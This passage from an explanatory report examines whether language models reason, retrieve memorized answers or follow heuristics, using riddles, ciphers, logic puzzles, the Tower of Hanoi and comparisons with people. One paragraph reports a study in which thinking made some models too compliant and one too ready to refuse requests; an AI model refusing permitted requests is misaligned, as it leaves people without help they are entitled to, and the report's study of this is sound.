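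Mistakes also do more damage when a model relies on a written state. When the researchers replaced random operations in the equation task, the model that wrote every equation did worse than the one that wrote none, because it carried errors from one equation to the next. Jo saw a hint of the same weakness when he followed up failures by asking how the car would get washed if the user walked. The model corrected itself at least 95% of the time without STAR, but in only two of the four failures with it.

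In these terms, "get the car to the car wash" is a useful state because the choice of transport follows directly from it. In the study by Lehmann and colleagues, the two numbers that a model recalls before comparing rivers serve the same purpose. But the theory doesn't explain how a model comes to write down an unstated constraint. In the equation and story tasks, the training examples showed the model which facts to record.

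### Where more reasoning does not help

Reasoning in writing can also lead a model to apply the wrong rule. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 short arguments and asked whether the conclusion followed. In some of them, everyday judgment and textbook logic disagree. Most people would conclude "you may have cake" from "you may have cake or fruit", but that step is invalid in standard formal logic. The step from "you ought to tell the truth" to "you ought to tell the truth or lie" is valid, although it sounds absurd.

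The table shows how often answers matched everyday judgment for four reasoning models and three ordinary chat models told to reason step by step.

| Everyday judgment | Textbook logic | Reasoning models | Chat models with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 100% | 99–100% |
| Reject | Reject | 100% | 81–100% |
| Reject | Accept | 2.5–22.5% | 25–67% |
| Accept | Reject | 12–40% | 48–93% |

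The reasoning models mostly gave the textbook answer, so their low scores do not mean that they made errors in logic. That answer rests on a defensible reading of a question about whether one statement follows from another. The everyday labels come from the literature in logic and linguistics, and Ozeki and colleagues have not yet checked them against many people's judgments.

Training probably explains the difference better than reasoning in writing does. When the chat models reasoned in writing, their agreement with everyday judgment on the disputed arguments rose from 64% to 70% for Llama 3.3 and from 35% to 46% for OLMo 3.1, but fell from 71% to 59% for Qwen3.

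Ozeki and colleagues conclude that instructions give only limited control over which standard a model uses, but instructions had a large effect on two of their four reasoning models. When told to answer as people naturally would, Qwen3's thinking version went from 28% to 76% agreement with everyday judgment, and OLMo 3.1 Think went from 31% to 75%. GPT-OSS-120B reached only 49%. At least the first two models can apply the everyday standard, although they don't do so by default.

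Reasoning can also change which errors a model makes without improving its judgment. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) compared four models' decisions to comply with or refuse requests, with thinking on and off. Between 70% and 97% of the decisions stayed the same. Thinking tended to make three models too compliant and GPT-OSS-20B too ready to refuse, and it did not consistently reduce both kinds of error in any of them. In the product study by Sun and colleagues, shoppers' remarks swayed the models at least as much with thinking on as with it off.

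## Inputs unlike the training data

When a model gets a familiar question right, it may have used a shortcut, remembered the answer or reasoned soundly. Questions unlike those in the training data can help distinguish these explanations, because each implies a different pattern of mistakes.

### What each description predicts

If a model's answers follow a fixed response curve, the trend researchers measured should continue outside the range they tested. The model should answer incorrectly whenever the cue favors a wrong answer, even if the question is familiar. For example, it should recommend walking to a car wash one meter away at least as strongly as to one 50 meters away.

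A model could also answer by *retrieval*, reproducing the answer that went with a similar text in its training data. Such a model should do well on famous problems, even hard ones. But it should keep giving the famous answer after someone changes a detail of the problem so that this answer is wrong.

A model that reasons should handle changed details and unfamiliar material, but only up to a limit. Even people who know how to multiply make mistakes multiplying two ten-digit numbers in their heads. The model's accuracy should fall as problems require more work, not as they become less familiar.

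| Change to the question | Fixed curve | Retrieval | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger cue that should not matter | Stronger preference for the cue's answer | No consistent effect | No effect |
| One deciding detail of a famous problem | Little or no effect | The famous answer persists | The answer changes |
| Less familiar material, equally difficult | No effect | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds |
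| Many more steps | No effect unless the cue changes | Accuracy falls beyond familiar lengths | Accuracy falls once the work exceeds the model's capacity |

Retrieval and reasoning are both compatible with failure on very long problems, so those failures are the hardest to interpret.

### Rare ciphers and altered word problems

A *shift cipher* replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, turns "hello" into "uryyb", and a shift of 10 turns it into "rovvy". The procedure is the same for both, but people have long used rot-13 online to hide spoilers, so models have probably seen far more examples of it. According to *Strategy-Induct* (2026), researchers found in 2024 that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B did well with the common shifts of 1, 3 and 13 but were less accurate with others.

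In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues trace such patterns to models learning by predicting the next word. The models they tested were more accurate at shift ciphers, Pig Latin, reversing text and swapping articles when the correct answer was a probable piece of text. How ordinary a decoded message sounds is a cue that should not affect how well a model decodes the letters. McCoy and colleagues also found it remarkable that a next-word predictor could do rot-13 at all.

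OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did substantially better on many of these tests. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1 was still more accurate on all four tasks when the right answer was a probable text. Better prompts can also narrow the gap. In *Strategy-Induct*, prompts that spelled out a strategy helped most with the rarer shifts, possibly because they told the model to continue from Z to A. The benefit varied by model. With a shift of 10, Llama 3.1 405B improved but GPT-4o got worse.

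*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) applied a similar test to school mathematics by varying the names and numbers in word problems. Zhao, Tan and colleagues cite it in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) as evidence that irrelevant changes, such as a distracting phrase, can substantially reduce accuracy. Newer models still have this problem to some extent. GPT-5-mini, for example, gave inconsistent answers to Jiang and Zhai's reworded puzzles.

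### Riddles with the trick removed

In June 2026, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues at Princeton published a more direct test of retrieval, *The Riddle Riddle*. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and edited each one to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he "rode out on Monday", and the answer is simply that Monday comes after Sunday. In another original, a horse on a five-meter rope reaches food 15 meters away because the rope isn't tied to anything. The altered version puts the food three meters away.

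Nine models, none using a thinking mode, answered each of the 60 questions ten times, each time giving one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. A language model judged the answers, and a human coder who checked 240 of them largely agreed with its judgments. The researchers also gave 100 adults six questions each, three of each type, with no time limit.

On average, the models answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5% of them correctly compared with 50.5% of the originals.

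| | Original riddles | Trick removed | Originals the model could complete almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
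| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | |

In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, models answered as if the trick were still there. They did respond partly to the edit, using an inventive reading in 82.7% of answers to the originals and 49.7% of answers to the altered versions, a difference of 33 percentage points. For people the figures were 63.3% and 11.6%, a difference of about 52 points. This difference is similar to selectivity, and by this measure people were more selective than the average model.

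Fascendini and colleagues tested for memorization by giving each model the first 40% of every original riddle and telling it to continue word for word. Models that could complete more of the riddles also solved more of them, but solved fewer of the altered versions. An increase of one standard deviation in how closely a model reproduced a riddle multiplied its odds of solving that riddle by 1.43 and its odds of solving the altered version by 0.76. Starting from a 50% chance of success, that would mean a rise to 59% on the original and a fall to 43% on the altered version.

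This would be expected if the models were retrieving answers. General difficulty would not explain it, since a harder pair should lower both scores. But a model can memorize a riddle and still answer an altered version correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each completed 43% of the riddles almost word for word, yet Gemini answered 86.0% of the altered versions correctly and Claude only 34.6%.

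One objection is that looking for a trick is sensible when a question sounds like a riddle, because such questions nearly always have one. Some of the altered questions are also odd things to ask seriously, such as what to call a fly with wings. Fascendini and colleagues reply that, even if the habit is statistically rational, the models are not checking whether a trick is needed. This reply is fair by the working definition of reasoning, because the detail that should have decided the answer had too little effect on it.

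The comparison with people is less even than it looks in the table. Each person saw both types of question in one sitting, so they may have realized that some had no trick. The models saw each question separately. The researchers also excluded people's answers to riddles the person already knew, but kept the models' answers to riddles the models had memorized. On the original riddles, the people's scores therefore mostly reflect solving, while the models' scores partly reflect recall.

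The choice of scoring rule matters less. The researchers had planned to accept only one answer per question, but accepted others when they found that some questions had more than one valid answer. Under the stricter rule, people scored 36.7% and 77.4%, and the models still did worse on the altered versions. Neither set of scores measures how the models would do after a long chain of thought.

### Written reasoning outside the training data

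Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model's training data contain, so they can't easily tell how unfamiliar a question is to the model. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on an artificial task. The models had to apply two operations to a string of letters. One was rot-13, and the other moved the first letter to the end. The models had to write out the intermediate result before the final answer, as in a chain of thought. For example, rot-13 turns APPLE into NCCYR, and moving the first letter to the end then gives CCYRN.

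When the test used the same combinations of operations as the training, every response was completely correct. The table shows the results for new combinations.

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Intermediate step correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except moving a letter twice | Moving a letter twice | 100% | 0.01% |
| All except rot-13 twice | Rot-13 twice | 100% | 0.01% |
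| Both operations, in one order only | Both operations, in the other order | 0% | 100% |

In the tests with a repeated operation, the models performed the first operation correctly but then continued as they would have with a similar combination from training. When the order was new, they wrote the intermediate step for the old order, which was wrong, but their final answers were correct because the order doesn't affect the result. For example, moving the first letter of APPLE to the end gives PPLEA, and applying rot-13 then gives CCYRN, the same result as applying rot-13 first.

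These results are strong evidence of retrieval in these models, because both operations were familiar. Zhao and colleagues also report scores of 0% in tests that included an operation the models had never seen, but those scores are weak evidence of it, because a model could not work out what an unknown operation does, however well it reasoned.

Length caused similar failures. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or remove letters to get back to four. But a little further training repaired the failures on new combinations, which the models learned quickly when about 0.015% of the further training data showed the new kind of problem.

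The researchers support their account with a mathematical bound:

average test loss ≤ average training loss + 2BΔ + B · √[ln(1/δ) / 2n]

B is the largest possible loss on one example, n is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Δ is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of examples under the training and test distributions, so it is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

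The bound limits how bad the failures can be but does not predict them. When Δ is 0.5, the second term equals B, the maximum possible loss, so at that value and above, the bound allows any result from perfect success to complete failure.

It is also unclear how far the experiment applies to large commercial models. A model trained on three combinations of two operations has little basis for learning that it can apply either operation to any result. Ordinary text contains far more operations and combinations, and the small models that Nadgir and colleagues studied did combine familiar steps into new solutions. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends after fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B on their task, but they acknowledge that an artificial language is much less rich than natural language.

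*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, September 2026) shows how a model can generalize widely and still fail on an easy case. Bhatia trained a small model on solutions to a million random arrangements of the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. The model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards. Memorization can't explain this, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements.

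However, the model failed on a board that was one move from the solution, and it kept making moves on a board that was already solved. It gave its first wrong moves a probability above 97%. Boards close to the solution are the easiest for a person, but only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of it, so a million training boards probably included none.

### Puzzles that grow longer

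The best-known dispute about new inputs concerns puzzles that researchers can make as long as they like. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models on four of them. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

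In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Checker Jumping requires swapping two rows of counters, and Blocks World requires restacking blocks. The researchers analyzed 25 responses per model at each puzzle size and used simulators to check every move.

Ordinary models did as well as or better than reasoning models on the smallest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, but accuracy fell to nearly zero for both as the puzzles grew. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping did not help.

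Solution length alone could not explain the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger examples of River Crossing are rare online, so models may have seen few of them in training. This would fit with models retrieving solutions they had seen, although the researchers did not measure how often either puzzle appears in the training data.

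### Replies to the puzzle study

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply whose text was mostly written by Claude Opus, correctly pointed out that the original tests included River Crossing problems with no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these problems in a later version of their paper, but noted that models had mostly failed starting at three pairs, where a solution exists.

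Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When he asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. Their success is weak evidence of reasoning because the program is a standard exercise that a model could have recalled.

The limit on output length does not explain most of the failures. Lawsen himself estimates that a solution for 12 disks fits within 64,000 tokens, but most models failed before nine disks. Shojaee and colleagues add that models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks. They also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the later version.

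*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of output length on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

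The same researchers found that Gemini could solve River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, which takes about 200 crossings. With a boat that size, one pair can simply ferry the others across. The model had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of moves was therefore a poor guide to difficulty in this puzzle, because finding one of those sequences was harder than following a long routine.

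### Why a sudden collapse is weak evidence

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test with nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They expected accuracy to decline gradually if the models reasoned and abruptly if the models relied on heuristics. They report abrupt declines, often of more than 50%, and conclude that the models use brittle heuristics.

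But a model that follows the right procedure with occasional slips would also show an abrupt decline. If it gets each move right with probability p, and every move has to be right, then

P(solved) = p^(2ⁿ − 1)

If a model has a 99.9% chance of getting each move right, its chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi is 94% with six disks, 77% with eight, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. Utsho and colleagues give the formula for this decline, which undermines their use of a sharp fall in success as a sign of heuristics.

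The same arithmetic explains why a small improvement can greatly extend what a model can do. The number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

H is about 69 steps when p is 0.99 and about 693 when p is 0.999. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that real models are more complicated, because their accuracy per step changes over a long task and they sometimes correct their mistakes.

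Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a formula in which small errors build up over the length of the task until their combined size crosses a threshold and the output changes:

accuracy = γ(q/2, q / (2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here c is the task length, r is the amount of noise, and q is roughly the number of ways the output can go wrong. Γ is the gamma function, and γ is its incomplete version, whose integral stops at the second argument. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this case for r = 0.0001 to a constant chance of error at each step, chosen so that the two agree at 100 steps.

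| Length of task | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that build up | 100% | 98% | 63% | 22% | 6% |
| Constant chance of error | 89% | 80% | 63% | 40% | 16% |

Raju and Netrapalli tested three reasoning models on eight tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, they relabeled the disks at random to prevent memorized solutions and gave the models the algorithm. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, following the formula. This could also explain why the algorithm did not help in the Apple study. If models already know the method and fail while carrying it out, telling them the method should make little difference.

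The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition at all. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made it follow one procedure, its accuracy fitted the formula. That result supports their explanation, although a formula with two parameters can fit many declining patterns.

Language models can carry out much longer procedures when the system around them controls errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built on language models that completed a Tower of Hanoi task of more than a million moves without a mistake. This result does not explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed within a few moves on River Crossing, where small errors had little time to build up.

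### Proofs of open problems

In 2026, AI systems solved several long-open problems in mathematics. Quanta Magazine reports that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved Paul Erdős's famous 1946 unit distance problem "in one shot" in May. The problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For example, the four corners of a unit square have four such pairs.

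Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs can grow only slightly faster than the number of points, n. For every positive ε, it should stay below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. To disprove this, the model had to show that, for some ε, some arrangements keep exceeding this limit as n grows. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026).

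A response curve over a few surface cues could not produce such a proof, because it gives the same output for any two questions with the same cues. Many unsolved problems are old, famous and about points in a plane, but each needs a different proof. At most, a curve could favor "true" or "false", which guessing would get right half the time. A proof also contains many steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones.

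Simple retrieval doesn't explain the result either, because nobody had published a disproof for the model to recall. The model may well have recalled known techniques, as mathematicians do, but it still had to combine them to fit this problem.

The proof rules out the claim that a few cues with fixed weights explain everything a language model can do, but it doesn't rule out heuristics altogether. A system could use thousands of learned rules to suggest promising steps and then discard the steps that fail. The arithmetic neurons described earlier show on a small scale that many partial rules can combine to give an exact answer.

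Such a proof is much weaker evidence of how models answer everyday questions in one step. Li and colleagues measured their car-wash curves before the model had written any reasoning, while a reasoning model can write a very long chain of thought when working on a proof. That text may be what makes the proof possible, and a model that answers immediately does not have it.

Another difference is that a mathematical problem states its conditions, whereas the car-wash question leaves the reader to infer that the car has to be at the car wash. On the closer pairs by Li and colleagues, models did much better when the prompt stated the constraint. A model could therefore be excellent at working from stated conditions and still overlook an unstated one.

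Mathematical success is also weak evidence of how often a model fails on easy questions. A solved problem shows the best a system can do, and researchers can discard failed attempts because they can check whether a proof is valid. Someone who asks for quick advice usually gets one answer and acts on it. GPT-5.4's score of 43.3% on the altered riddles does not conflict with OpenAI's proof, because the two results came from different models working under very different conditions.

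### How to test the predictions

Most of the curves in this report describe data that researchers had already collected. A better test would be to fit each description on one range of questions, publish its forecasts, and only then collect answers outside that range. For example, researchers could measure a model's walking score between 200 meters and five kilometers, then forecast its score at ten meters. They would have to publish the formula too, because a straight line and an S-shaped curve can be close in the middle and differ widely at the ends.

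The same approach would test explanations of the puzzle failures. In the invented example above, both kinds of error give 63% accuracy at 100 steps, but at 200 steps one would give 22% and the other 40%. With 200 trials at that length, chance would typically move the result by only about three percentage points, so one test should be enough to distinguish them.

The most useful questions are those for which fixed heuristics and reasoning would produce different answers. Suppose a model usually recommends walking for short trips, and its training data include the viral car-wash question with the correct answer.

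| New question | Fixed curve | Retrieval | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car wash is five meters away | Walk | Drive | Drive |
| The user is going there to buy a gift card | Walk | Drive | Walk |
| The user is returning a rental van to a depot 50 meters away | Walk | Depends on the closest remembered question | Drive |

A model that answers "drive", "walk" and "drive" fits only the forecasts for reasoning. The retrieval account can explain either answer to the van question if researchers decide afterward which memorized question was closest. They would need to choose a measure of similarity in advance, and check what the model has memorized with a test like the one for the riddles.

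Forecasts should be probabilities, because models often give different answers to the same question. A common way to score a forecast is to average −ln(p) over the model's answers, where p is the probability the forecast gave to each answer. Lower scores are better. If a model answers "drive" nine times out of ten, a forecast of 90% for "drive" scores 0.33 and a forecast of 20% scores 1.47. This score penalizes confident mistakes and allows a fair comparison between a curve with two parameters and a rule with none.

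Researchers would also have to test the same version of the model throughout and keep the new questions private until it has answered them, since published questions can end up in a later model's training data. They could publish a digital fingerprint of the questions with the forecasts, so readers can later confirm that nobody changed the questions after seeing the answers.

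## Whether people answer in the same way

Several researchers have now given people and models the same questions. When a model gets an easy question wrong, critics often conclude that it used a heuristic where a person would have reasoned, and they need evidence about people to support that comparison.

### The car-wash question put to people

Wunderlich worked with Rapidata, a company that collects people's answers online, to ask 10,000 people the car-wash question. The people had the same two options as the models, and 71.5% chose "drive". He had expected a far higher figure. Only seven of his 53 models did better over ten runs.

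He compares this result with GPT-5's seven correct answers out of ten, but GPT-5 answered ten times and changed its answer, while each person answered once. The poll would give the same result if 71.5% of people always chose "drive" and the rest never did, so it doesn't measure how consistent any one person is.

The poll also leaves open how many people noticed that the car had to be there. Suppose a share k noticed and chose "drive", and everyone else picked at random:

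k + (1 − k) / 2 = 0.715

Then k is 0.43, so fewer than half would have noticed. If everyone else chose "walk" instead, k would be 0.715.

Some people may have noticed that the car has to be at the car wash and still had a reason to choose "walk". Listeners usually assume that a question is sincere. Someone whose dirty car is in the driveway has no reason to ask whether to walk to the car wash, so the question suggests something unusual, such as a car that is already there. On this view, many of the 28.5% who chose "walk" understood the question differently rather than failing to reason. Models explained their answers, mostly by citing the short distance, but people had only two buttons, so nobody knows how many had the other reading in mind. Adding to the question that the car is in the driveway would largely settle this.

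The poll also did not vary the distance. To find out whether people have a sloping response curve too, researchers would have to ask them about car washes at several distances, as Li and colleagues did with models. The trained raters who checked Li and colleagues' closer pairs were far more accurate than the people in this poll, but they answered different questions and took more care.

### Believable conclusions

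Psychologists have known for decades that people's beliefs interfere with their logic. A *syllogism* is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. From "all students read" and "some people who read are professors", it does not follow that some students are professors, and most people see this. But if the second premise is "some people who read write essays", many people accept that some students write essays, although the argument has the same faulty form. Evans and colleagues found in 1983 that people accepted invalid syllogisms about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

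In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested whether a problem's content affects models' reasoning as it affects people's, and later added human participants. They wrote new problems so that the models could not have memorized the answers. The five models, now several generations old, included Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Like people, all five judged syllogisms more accurately when logic and belief agreed. The errors of both people and models were mostly accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

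The effect depended on difficulty. When told that puddles are bigger than seas, people and models nearly always inferred that seas are smaller than puddles, even though that is plainly false. Both did poorly on a much harder problem, the *Wason selection task*. In the classic version, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, one must turn over the D and the 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose the D and the 3.

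The task is easier when the rule is familiar, such as a minimum age for drinking alcohol. In the tests by Lampinen and colleagues, where everyone had to choose exactly two cards, people overall did not clearly do better than random choice, which succeeds one time in six. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, did better than chance with realistic rules but not with arbitrary ones. Models were generally more accurate than people and also did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, though for two of the five models the difference between rule types was only marginally significant.

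People and models made somewhat different mistakes. People tended to choose the two cards that the rule mentions. Models did this less often, and were more likely to choose a card like the F, which cannot break the rule. Lampinen and colleagues note that this difference depends partly on how they scored the models' answers.

Newer models vary widely in how much belief biases their logical judgments, and at least some show almost none of this bias, which people still have. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), 12 of 14 models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted, and the average gap was 10.8 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell only from 100% to 98.6% when they conflicted, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 85.3% to 53.6%. Training a model to reason in writing does not guarantee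 a small gap, since the accuracy of the thinking version of Qwen3-Next 80B fell from 86.3% to 58.3%.

### Coffee, stew and a stove

Logic problems are an unusual test because their content is supposed to be irrelevant. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, studied reasoning about everyday cause and effect, which requires some knowledge of the world. They gave 433 short questions to 46 models, 42 of them open-weight, and 142 people each answered 55 of the questions. Each question had two options for filling in a blank, which was either the outcome of an action or its cause.

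People were right 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The table shows their accuracy on eight of the 11 kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Example | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| An action changes an object's state | Water goes into an empty cup | 92% |
| An action moves an object | One side of a seesaw goes down | 88% |
| An action leaves an object's state alone | An empty glass is on the table while the sink fills | 79% |
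| An action leaves an object's position alone | Someone bumps the lamp next to a glass | 70% |
| In front or behind, distant place | Someone turns around while facing a city | 75% |
| In front or behind, nearby object | Someone turns around while facing a painting | 67% |
| Compass direction, distant place | Someone turns around south of a city | 64% |
| Compass direction, nearby object | Someone turns around south of a painting | 58% |

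Turning around does not change whether a painting or a city is to the north, but people were slightly more accurate about cities.

Models had trouble with the same kinds of question as people. Gemma 4 12B, an open-weight model from Google, resembled people most. Across the 22 combinations of question type and format, its average decision score for the right answer over the wrong one had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy. The resemblance was weaker but still present among individual questions within a type. It also remained after Studdiford and Lupyan controlled for how common the word sequences were.

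A single word could lead people and models to make the same mistake. If soup is on the stove and someone turns the stove on, both agree that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table when someone turns the stove on, it should get colder, but both often answer "warmer". People did much better when the researchers told them that the soup got colder and asked where it had been.

In another set of questions, Studdiford and Lupyan changed only an object that should not affect the answer. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people answered that the coffee would get colder. When stew was on the table instead, fewer than 1% said it would get colder. Nearly everyone failed the stew question by the working definition of reasoning, because the stew was also on the table and that should have decided the answer.

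The 79% may also overstate how many people took the table into account. People expect coffee to go cold, so they might answer "colder" without thinking about where it was. A question about coffee on the stove would test this. The stew question is ambiguous in the same way as the car wash question. Readers expect a story to mention the stove for a reason, so they may assume that the stew ends up on it. The researchers acknowledge that their problems have some inherent ambiguity, and they asked only which answer was more likely.

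Carelessness is a weaker explanation for people's wrong answers. Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group and repeated the questions that participants had missed. Getting a question wrong the first time multiplied the odds of getting it wrong again by about 3.8, and some people wrote justifications for their wrong answers. The researchers also checked whether participants had used chatbots, which would make the similarity between people and models meaningless. They found no separate group whose answers closely followed a model's.

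### Which parts of a model make it answer like a person

The shared errors could come from an abstract understanding that people and models apply unreliably, or from responses tied to particular objects and settings. Studdiford and Lupyan looked for both inside the models, focusing on attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

For each question, they wrote three edits that reversed the right answer, such as changing "North" to "South", and three that left it alone, such as changing "painting" to "mountain". They then patched each head's activity from the edited versions into the original question and measured the effect:

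Δ = D(original) − D(original with the replaced head)

D is the decision score for the right answer over the wrong one. A head's *abstraction score* is the average Δ over the edits that reverse the answer, and its *content score* is the average over the other edits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that D is normally 4, that activity from the "South" version lowers it to 1, and that activity from the "mountain" version lowers it to 3.5. The abstraction score is then 4 − 1 = 3 and the content score is 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, so this head responds mainly to the relation rather than the object. The researchers called such heads *abstraction-sensitive* and the opposite kind *content-sensitive*.

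They found heads of both kinds in Gemma 4 12B. This fits a study of syllogisms by Kim and colleagues, described in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026). The study found that models learn ways of reasoning that are independent of content, but that these are entangled with knowledge of the world.

Studdiford and Lupyan then silenced heads by setting their output to zero. Silencing the most content-sensitive heads quickly made Gemma's answers less like people's. Silencing the most abstraction-sensitive heads had a smaller effect, even less than silencing heads at random. The same difference between the two kinds appeared when they combined the 15 top models. They conclude that models answer like people because the models match patterns.

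Some of the lost likeness may instead reflect general damage. Silencing the content-sensitive heads also did more harm to the models' performance on the questions, and these heads tend to be in earlier layers, where damage can disrupt everything that follows. The researchers could test this by silencing random heads from the same layers. The original result also held for the questions that differ only in the object, such as coffee and stew, but that is less surprising, because any difference between those answers has to start with the object's name.

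The study also used the heads' activity to predict how many people would get a question right. Content-sensitive heads again did better, but after accounting for the type of question and how common its wording was, they explained only slightly more of the variation in human accuracy, at most about five percentage points. The study didn't record participants' brain activity, so this prediction is its only link between the heads and people.

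### The strongest models

The most accurate models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, compared with 71% for people and 61% for Gemma 4 12B. This is partly unavoidable, because a model that makes few mistakes can't make many of the same mistakes as people. DeepSeek-R1 also reasoned in writing before answering, while people usually answered without writing anything down. Even so, it resembled people somewhat, in that it wrote longer chains of thought on questions that people more often got wrong.

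Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that training has taught the strongest models which features matter for a task, rather than giving them a more abstract picture of the world, but they could not examine these models internally and have no direct evidence for this. Either way, a model that learns from human text doesn't have to keep human errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro's small belief bias on syllogisms supports this.

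### Whether the same standard disqualifies people

Irrelevant details change people's answers as well as language models' answers. Critics of language models often argue that a system whose answers change in this way is not really reasoning. By that standard, people don't really reason either, which Studdiford and Lupyan consider dubious. They accept instead that a system can be sensitive to content and still reason. Lampinen and colleagues had similarly suggested that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree in both people and models.

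This comparison with people is a good reply to anyone who takes one strange error as proof that models cannot reason at all. It is a weaker reply to the narrower claim that a model failed to reason about a particular question, because a person who thinks the stew gets warmer has failed on that question too. Whether an answer is correct depends on the facts of the case, not on how people usually answer. A user who walks to the car wash arrives without a car, even if three in ten people would also have walked.

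One objection to the comparison is that people can correct themselves. Studdiford and Lupyan agree that a person who misplaces the painting can later recognize the mistake. Participants in their second group often repeated their errors, but nobody had told them they were wrong, so the repetition is weak evidence of how they would respond to a challenge. Taking longer was associated with better performance on the realistic Wason problems, perhaps because extra thought helps or because more careful people take longer. Even mathematicians solve fewer than half of the arbitrary versions, according to research that Lampinen and colleagues cite.

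Models can also correct themselves when asked a pointed question. When Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how the car would get washed if the user walked, it nearly always changed its answer. It would be better to compare how often people and models notice a mistake without being prompted.

Another objection is that people and models don't always make the same mistakes. Fascendini and colleagues found that when they removed the trick from riddles, people did better and models did worse. So the similarity between people's and models' answers about everyday cause and effect does not extend to every kind of question.

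Even identical errors can have different causes. Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for belief bias in models. A model might copy mistakes that people made in its training text, or it might develop the bias independently, because most of what people write is believable and favoring believable statements helps it predict the next word. Training a model on text that is equally believable but contains fewer human errors of logic would help separate these explanations, since the bias should shrink if it comes from copying.

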